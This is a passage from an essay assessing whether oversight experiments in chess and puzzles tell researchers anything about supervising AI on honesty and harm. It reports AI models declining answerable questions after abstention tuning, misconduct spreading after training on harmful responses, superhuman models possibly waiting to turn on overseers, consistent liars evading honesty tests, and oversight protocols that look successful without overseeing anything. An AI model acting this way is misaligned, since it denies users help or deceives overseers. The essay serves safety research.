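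This is the clearest case here of training on checkable problems changing something close to honesty in another subject. But a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, and the researchers did not test whether theirs still answered the answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested this in three models tuned to abstain, using a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. After tuning, all three abstained correctly more often but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. Correct abstentions rose from 36% to 89% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57% to 90% for a 7-billion-parameter one. But these two attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and their accuracy on those questions fell by more than half. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, 43% of which it had answered correctly before tuning.

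Other results are more favorable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) included unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning and rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining to answer them and for explaining what was missing. It reports better abstention with no loss on answerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave partial credit for "I don't know" and found that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The amount of credit matters because, by the arithmetic above, if "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, guessing earns more on average only when the chance of being right is above 30%.

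All of these remedies require someone to know which questions have answers, and even in mathematics that takes work. Shi and colleagues used a language model to make problems unanswerable. Two of them checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of the alterations had failed, though their agreement was only moderate. For a disputed question about harm, people would also have to agree on whether an answer exists.

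Saying "I don't know" is also only part of honesty. A model that says it about something it knows is being dishonest, and a refusal rate counts that answer the same as one given out of real uncertainty.

### Misconduct outside the training domain

None of the three studies of game and puzzle training measured whether it made models more or less likely to deceive or give harmful advice. The closest evidence comes from training on deliberately bad examples. Earlier researchers found that a model trained only to write insecure code could then endorse extremist politics. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) asked what determines how far such misconduct spreads.

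In one study, researchers combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained models on harmful responses in one of the twelve combinations, such as medical advice, and tested them on all twelve. The harmful behavior spread more readily to other topics within the same task than to other tasks within the same topic. For example, training on bad medical advice led to bad financial advice more than to bad medical summaries.

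Askin and colleagues found that good conduct spreads differently from misconduct. Training a misbehaving model on good responses from almost any of the twelve combinations reduced misconduct to nearly zero in all of them. Training on chess might therefore instill good conduct even though choosing a move has little in common with advising someone. But these models had been well behaved before the researchers corrupted them, so the training may have restored old behavior instead of teaching anything new. The experiment also used no games, and its good examples were explicitly safe and helpful, unlike good chess moves.

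### Will more checkable tasks be enough?

Developers already train on far more than one game. In a February 2026 interview for Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that broad training produces generalization. In pretraining, he said, GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2 began to after learning from a wide sample of the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

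Patel pointed out that Amodei was more confident about tasks that can be verified, and asked whether this showed a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei replied that models already show "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He was almost certain that this would continue. His small remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If he is wrong, many skills would still transfer from checkable tasks, but not completely.

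Bowkis and colleagues answer this argument. They agree that models write well and that writing is a fuzzy task. But people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on human feedback about it, or on a model's critiques of its own work. They think such training explains the good writing better than spillover from mathematics or code does. The explanation doesn't extend to hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because human feedback on those is unreliable.

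Their reply is plausible, but they don't report an experiment that separates the two explanations. Commercial models can't settle the question either, because they receive both kinds of training. Amodei counts subjective rewards from human feedback as part of reinforcement learning. A fairer test would copy the design of the puzzle experiment by training a model only on checkable tasks, then having people compare its essays with the original model's. Better essays would support Amodei's claim on tasks that people can judge, but would leave it untested on the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

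Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to train reasoning models with less human input in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They still describe extending these methods to open-ended tasks as difficult, because reliable rewards are harder to obtain there. Newer models' scores on TASTE also show no sign of spillover, though that benchmark is small and measures preferences.

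### Training proxies and true tasks

A developer could choose practice tasks that are closer to the real work than chess is. Bowkis and colleagues call the real work the *true task* and the easier training task the *training proxy*. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score because the results are known.

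There is some reason to expect transfer here, since both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and a model that got very good at the proxy might have learned a lot about what drives that behavior. However, the proxy can be no better than the tests it uses. For example, MASK counts a consistent lie as an honest mistake, so a model trained to predict MASK results would get full marks for predicting that label, and it might then design experiments that miss consistent liars.

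The developer would also have trouble finding out whether this had happened. Measuring transfer requires scoring the model's experiments before and after training on the proxy, and the developer is using a proxy because nobody can score those experiments reliably. If reviewers approved more experiments after training, the experiments might be better, or they might only look better.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict it without scoring the true task, or they could find better ways to score it, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge. In the meantime, they suggest experiments on substitute tasks with known answers, such as research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. A researcher could train models on several proxies and see which proxy most improves the models' judgment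 about those projects. That would be far more informative than another mathematics benchmark, though someone would still have to argue that finished projects resemble open questions.

They are less worried that performance might decline between training and real use. Developers can reduce that decline by continuing to train on data from real use.

### What a more skillful model says about supervision

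In the chess and puzzle experiments, Stockfish or a checking program supplied the rewards. No weak supervisor gave the model wrong labels during reinforcement learning, so the results can't show whether a student would avoid copying a supervisor's mistakes. A large gain on ZebraLogic is compatible with any PGR, high or low.

Practice can even make a model more skillful without changing its PGR. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60, its student 75 and the ceiling model 90, for a PGR of 0.5. If practice on puzzles raised the student to 78 and the ceiling to 96, the student would have recovered 18 points of a 36-point gap, and its PGR would still be 0.5. The developer would have a better model but no better way of supervising it. Conversely, a method developed on chess could work on judgments of harm even if chess practice did not improve a model's judgment, because the developer would apply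 the method to a model that had never practiced chess.

Skill transfer matters to supervision mainly when the supervision method relies on the skill being transferred. In the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. If practice on puzzles made a model better at checking an argument step by step, it might make the model a better critic. The auxiliary confidence loss trains a student toward its own answers, which helps only if those answers are usually better than the supervisor's labels where the two disagree. Training that rewards guessing could weaken this method if it also made the student more confident in answers it had no basis for. A developer who gives a model a lot of additional checkable training should therefore retest the supervision method, even if it worked before.

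## What success or failure in a game allows one to infer

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, urged researchers to practice on models that already have more knowledge than the people overseeing them. She didn't think Go was a good place to practice, because the rules determine who won and nobody has to judge the moves. Top players might not even recognize the program AlphaGo Zero's moves as good, but the result of each game can still bring out all the skill the program is capable of, and this would also work for a much larger program. Cotra preferred tasks such as giving health advice, where no program scores the answers and a model may have information that its human raters can't recognize as correct.

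Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commenting on Cotra's draft, replied that perfect ground truth removes only some problems. A developer can learn from wins and losses how well a system plays, but not what aims it acquired while learning. He thought how much this matters depends on how far training can go. In tic-tac-toe, a program soon plays perfectly and gains nothing from being smarter, whereas greater intelligence keeps helping on a real-world problem. In Go, he thought some training methods might produce a system that just plays very well and others a dangerous one. Cotra then narrowed her claim to *outer alignment*, which means giving a system the right training signal, and left open *inner alignment*, which concerns what the system ends up pursuing.

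Her argument applies to programs that learn from winning and losing. But the student in a weak-to-strong chess experiment is never given the answer key, so the experimenters deliberately recreated the problem that she says Go lacks. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because a student with a PGR of 1 plays as well as the ceiling model, and its score would be the same whatever goal it was pursuing.

### The leap of faith

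Chess experimenters never have to rely on answers that nobody can check, but overseers of very capable models would. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike calls this a "leap of faith on generalization". He grants that overseers would have evidence from other settings and could check a few cases at great expense. But he expects superhuman models to understand when the leap is happening, which makes it a natural moment for them to turn on their overseers. More chess results wouldn't show whether a model was waiting for that moment, because it would do just as well at chess either way.

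Leike dislikes the leap and suggests uses of weak supervision that avoid it. A developer could train a model with methods that help people check its work, then evaluate it with a second model trained on human labels using the best weak-to-strong technique. Weak supervision could also reduce the number of human labels those methods need. Or it could serve as one of many consistency checks, along with asking the same question in different ways and comparing the model's claims with what researchers know about its inner workings. Each new check raises the level of ability a model would need to lie consistently, as with the strict checks that Christiano proposed for answers about French. A method that succeeded in games would need less further evidence to justify using it in these roles than to justify using it as the sole source of supervision.

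In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposes a different starting point for this inference. Researchers can build *model organisms*, which are models they have deliberately made misaligned in a way they know how to evaluate. He suspects that the strongest evidence for a training method's safety will eventually come from testing it on these models first. As with chess, researchers would be inferring from cases people can check to cases they can't. But a model organism can have a hidden aim, which is much closer to what overseers worry about than anything in a chess puzzle.

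### Two meanings of "lower bound"

Defenders of games can accept all this and still say that a game sets a lower bound. The phrase has two meanings, which are easy to run together. One is a lower bound on difficulty: judging honesty is at least as hard as chess, so a method that fails in chess will fail on honesty. The other is a lower bound on performance: a method will do at least as well on honesty as it did in chess. If *q* is how well the method does, the two claims are

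difficulty: *q*(honesty) ≤ *q*(chess)

performance: *q*(honesty) ≥ *q*(chess)

The difficulty claim and the performance claim need opposite assumptions. The difficulty claim assumes that chess is the easier case, because honesty lacks exact answers and a fully visible state. The performance claim assumes that chess is the harder case, perhaps because pretraining makes truth more salient to a language model than good chess moves. Both assumptions can hold only if the method does equally well on chess and honesty.

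If the difficulty claim is true, researchers can use chess to rule out methods but not to approve them, and the reverse holds if the performance claim is true. Readers who think game results are over-optimistic are committed to something like the difficulty claim, since they believe that methods do better in games than elsewhere. They should therefore take a failure in a game seriously, even if successes don't impress them.

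Burns and colleagues' results on tasks other than honesty include counterexamples to both the claim that a method that fails in a game will fail elsewhere and the claim that one that succeeds in a game will succeed elsewhere. With the smallest supervisors, plain training recovered almost none of the gap on chess but more than a fifth of it on language tasks, so a researcher who used chess to eliminate methods would have dropped one that worked. Bootstrapping helped on chess but not on the preference data.

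A defender of the difficulty claim could reasonably object that the tasks in the first comparison also differed in format, and that many of the language tasks had textbook answers anyway. But this objection applies equally to comparing chess with honesty. The claim is safe only if the two tasks differ in nothing except the missing properties, and they also differ in format, in how much relevant text the model has read, and in how far apart the supervisor and student are.

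The claim is about accuracy and may not hold for PGR, even when nothing else differs. Suppose a supervisor, student and ceiling model score 70, 78 and 90 in a game, so the PGR is 8/20, or 0.4. The experimenters then hide some of the information, and the scores fall to 50, 70 and 85. All three models do worse, but the PGR rises to 20/35, or about 0.57, because the supervisor's score fell the most.

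### How far a result should move an estimate

It is probably unrealistic to expect strict bounds from any experiment, but a game result can still be useful if it makes success elsewhere more or less likely. To illustrate how much with invented numbers, suppose that 30 out of 100 methods would work on some fuzzy task. Each of those 30 has a 90% chance of succeeding in a game, and each of the other 70 has a 60% chance.

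Of the 30 good methods, 27 succeed in the game. So do 42 of the 70 others. A researcher who sees a success should therefore raise the estimate that the method works on the fuzzy task from 30% to

27 / (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

Three good methods and 28 others fail, so a failure lowers the estimate to

3 / (3 + 28) ≈ 10%

Failure is more informative than success in this game, because good methods rarely fail while bad ones often succeed. If good methods succeeded 60% of the time and bad ones 50%, a success would raise the probability that a method is good from 30% to only 34%, and a failure would lower it to only 26%. Filtering methods with the game would then be a bad idea, because it would discard 12 of the 30 good methods and leave a pool hardly better than the original.

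Each position on game results amounts to a choice of these two numbers:

| Position | Chance of success in the game if the method works on the fuzzy task | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but imperfect evidence | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Over-optimistic | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Nearly uninformative | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
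| Completely uninformative | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Strict bound on difficulty | 100% | 60% | 42% | 0% |
| Strict bound on performance | 60% | 0% | 100% | 15% |

In this table, people who think games give over-optimistic results and people who think games are nearly uninformative draw the same conclusion from a success but different conclusions from a failure. It is therefore odd that discussion of game results concentrates on the successes, and researchers have a reason to publish the methods that didn't work.

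There is a little evidence about the real values. The first number is how often methods that work on a fuzzy task also work on a crisp one. When Anthropic moved two methods from chat preferences to mathematics and code, three of the four attempts succeeded. Both methods came from one search with one pair of models, so we can't tell from this whether the rate is 60% or 90%. For the second number, bootstrapping succeeded in a game and failed on a fuzzy task, but one example doesn't give a rate.

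*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes how a useless oversight method could succeed. In a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, a strong model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On grade-school math, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be very accurate without overseeing anything. If many methods succeed on puzzles mainly because the strong model is already cooperative, useless methods will often succeed too, and success is weak evidence that a method works.

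They propose a measure that avoids this. The experimenters have the model argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and record how strongly the judge believes it each time:

score difference = log(belief when it argues for the truth) − log(belief when it argues for the falsehood)

If a judge gives the truthful model 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the difference in their log scores is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the difference is zero, because the judge believes both completely. In a small test on 100 math problems where only the arguing models had a calculator, debate did best. Consultancy, where the judge questions a single model, did worse than leaving the judge alone. The score difference is a better test than the judge's accuracy, but it assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that wants to deceive. Sudhir and colleagues also acknowledge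 that methods may do well on it only where ground truth is available.

Other fields have measured how often comparisons between methods survive a change of task. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that rankings of algorithms on randomly generated tasks largely agreed with rankings on clinically meaningful ones, and even held across two datasets. It recommends the random tasks only as a first pass and calls the result across datasets preliminary. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) found that when one setup did significantly better than another on the original task, the advantage usually survived a simple change of vocabulary but was much less likely to survive a very strong change of domain. All these tasks have answer keys, and going from chess to harm is surely a larger change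 than any tested in these papers.

Successes in several games are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If three games gave independent results, three successes would raise the estimate in the first example from 30% to 59%. But chess, Go and Sudoku share the same four properties, so a method that exploits exact answers could succeed in all of them for the same reason. If success in one guaranteed success in the others, the first success would raise the estimate to 39% and the other two would add nothing. A result from a game that lacks one of these properties would add more evidence than a result from another game that has all four.

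### Removing one property at a time

Researchers can make such games by removing a single property while keeping the models, the format and the size of the gap the same. They could then measure how much worse the method does. They could still score it using answers from a record that the models can't see.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) uses Regent Chess, a variant in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. The software logs every transfer, so the experimenter can tell which piece was the Regent at any point. A language model states the probability that the Regent is on a square, and when the model captures a piece there, the experimenter compares that probability with the log. The captured pieces aren't a representative sample, because a player is less likely to leave the real Regent where an opponent can take it.

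The experiment tests whether a model's beliefs about the board are accurate, not whether it reports them honestly. Researchers could bring it closer to a test of honesty by asking a player where its own Regent is, which the player should know, and comparing the answer with the log. But misleading an opponent is part of the game, as it is in Mafia, so the player would need a reason to think the question came from outside the game.

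Hiding information also changes what counts as a correct move. In chess or Go, the right move is the one that leads to the best position. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which presents a program for the board game Stratego, explains that the right choice is subtler when players have secrets. In poker, for example, a player who always bluffs with a weak hand becomes predictable, and so does one who never bluffs. Good players mix the two, so neither action is the single correct label. An experiment that removes full observability therefore also removes some exact correctness, and it no longer isolates one property.

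Games with hidden information still allow a kind of oracle. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that beat the world's best human players at Fog of War chess, a variant where players see only part of the board. A weak-to-strong experiment could score a student by its results against Obscuro instead of by matching moves. It could also ask only about facts, such as where a hidden piece stands, which would keep the answers exact but leave out strategy.

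Players can also hide their intentions. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a person played against the engine Komodo 12 with three human advisors, one honest and two deceptive, whose roles were secret. This is a good model of an overseer who needs expert help and doesn't know which experts to trust. But one game with volunteers can't show how often deception works. Bad chess advice also often leads to visible trouble a few moves later, so the player can gradually work out who is lying, which an overseer may not be able to do.

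Burns and colleagues planted different kinds of errors in the labels for language tasks, and researchers could do the same in chess. Neither experiment can show which biases human overseers will have.

Suppose a supervisor labels 50,000 ordinary chess puzzles, and the experimenters then tell the student that a stalemated player now loses instead of drawing, but leave the old labels unchanged. An engine adapted to the new rule finds the puzzles where the best move has changed. If the student still gives the old move on those puzzles, it has followed its labels instead of the rules they were meant to express. Accuracy on the other puzzles shows whether the announcement made the student less accurate more generally.

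Giving a student a new chess rule would test something that the photograph experiments of Jeon and colleagues don't, because blurring a photograph makes it unfamiliar without changing what it shows. But a new chess rule is complete and precise once stated, while reviewers continue to disagree about some of the words in a revised harm policy. A student that adapted perfectly to the rule might therefore still be unable to apply the policy.

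To test how a student handles disputed goals, two supervisors could label the same positions according to different aims, one maximizing the chance of a win and the other avoiding any risk of losing. They would agree on most forced checkmates and disagree when a player who is slightly behind could gamble. An engine could estimate the best move for each aim, so experimenters could see whether the student adopts one aim, mixes them, or learns to ask which applies. They could also vary the share of labels from each supervisor to see whether one who provides only 40% has any effect on the student's moves.

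Such an experiment could show whose goal a training method favors, which is useful because developers might otherwise not notice. It can't show whose goal the method should favor. The disagreement is also much more clear-cut than the one about the cancelled insurance policy, since both supervisors know exactly what they want and the experimenters know it too.

Testing the properties one at a time could miss problems that appear only in combination. A student might perform well with biased labels alone or hidden pieces alone, but fail with both. Honesty lacks both observability and exact correctness, so a game meant to resemble it should lack both too. Harm lacks all four properties, and removing all four from chess would leave little reason to use it.

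### Answers from experts

In many real tasks, experts know the answer and novices don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using such tasks as substitutes for tasks that nobody can judge. This design is called sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues, who first tried it in 2022, credit it to Cotra.

The experiment used specialized exam questions and reading questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to answer. For each task, five people worked on 100 questions with a chatbot that often made mistakes. The researchers excluded one person per task who did very well unaided, because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack the model's knowledge. With the chatbot's help, the others scored about 10 percentage points above the chatbot alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided scores.

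This test involved only eight people, who talked to a finished chatbot and didn't train one, and Bowman and colleagues say that the approach didn't fully succeed. A commenter on Hubinger's essay says that the test "worked wonderfully" and takes it as evidence that each generation of AI can help people align the next, but that conclusion is too strong. Bowman and colleagues also used existing answer keys in place of experts, which made the experiment cheaper but limited it to multiple-choice questions. It therefore provides little evidence about questions on which the experts would have had to exercise judgment.

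A fuller version would use open-ended work, such as writing a treatment plan or reviewing a contract, and have real experts grade it. It would be closer to oversight than chess is, because the novices would make human mistakes and the task would be fuzzy. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar weak-to-strong experiment in which third-graders supervise today's strongest models. Results like those from small-model supervisors would make the original experiments more credible.

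Neither design can reveal mistakes that the experts also make. If doctors share a false belief about a treatment, a model that correctly rejects it will lose points. The overseers of superhuman models will be the most expert people there are, and what they lack may be different from what a third-grader lacks.

### Finished research and forecasts

Questions that experts can't answer yet can be answered later. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing models on research that finished after their training data ended. They suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and comparing how well it continues with how well people did. More projects would be available for testing older models, because their training data ended earlier. Non-experts could also try to reach the known result with an agent's help, which would test the human supervision as well as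 the model.

These are proposals, and Bowkis and colleagues report no results from them. The proposed tests would measure research judgment much more directly than mathematics does, since the agent would have to decide which experiments to run and what ambiguous results mean. But finished projects are not representative of all research. Researchers tend to abandon questions that turn out to be intractable, and journals favor positive results, so a model could score well by predicting that every project will succeed. A finished project can also reach a wrong conclusion, so a test set compiled in 1880 might have rewarded models for endorsing the luminiferous aether.

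Forecasts avoid one weakness of finished research, where the answer already exists and may leak. A weak supervisor could label questions about next year's events, and a strong student could learn from the labels before anyone knew the answers. The researchers would have to commit to the student's predictions before they could check any of them, as overseers would. Unlike some overseers, they would eventually find out whether the predictions were right.

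*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a forecaster to predict how far a small open model's answers depend on details of the input and how consistent they are across repeated runs. The forecaster learned from three parts of a fact-checking dataset and was tested on a fourth, about numerical claims. Its predictions of input sensitivity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the model's actual behavior, compared with 0.32 for GPT-5.4's predictions. For consistency, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.22. Training the forecaster on two datasets also improved its predictions on a third, but only after some further training on the third.

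This is encouraging for predicting behavior that researchers can observe by running the model again. But the forecasts that matter most for a safety assessment are about what a model would do in situations too dangerous to try, and nobody could provide the further training for those. Most forecasting questions also resolve only once, and a single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was good. Researchers therefore need many questions that resemble the ones they care about.

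Bowkis and colleagues also want tests on events that are correlated, as the findings in a safety assessment are. Suppose three candidates from the same party each have an even chance of winning. If their races were unrelated, all three would win one time in eight, but if a national swing decided every race, all three would win half the time. A model could give the right odds for each race and still be wrong by a factor of four about the chance that all three win. Election results would soon expose that mistake, but they wouldn't show whether the model could recognize a hidden assumption shared by ten alignment papers.
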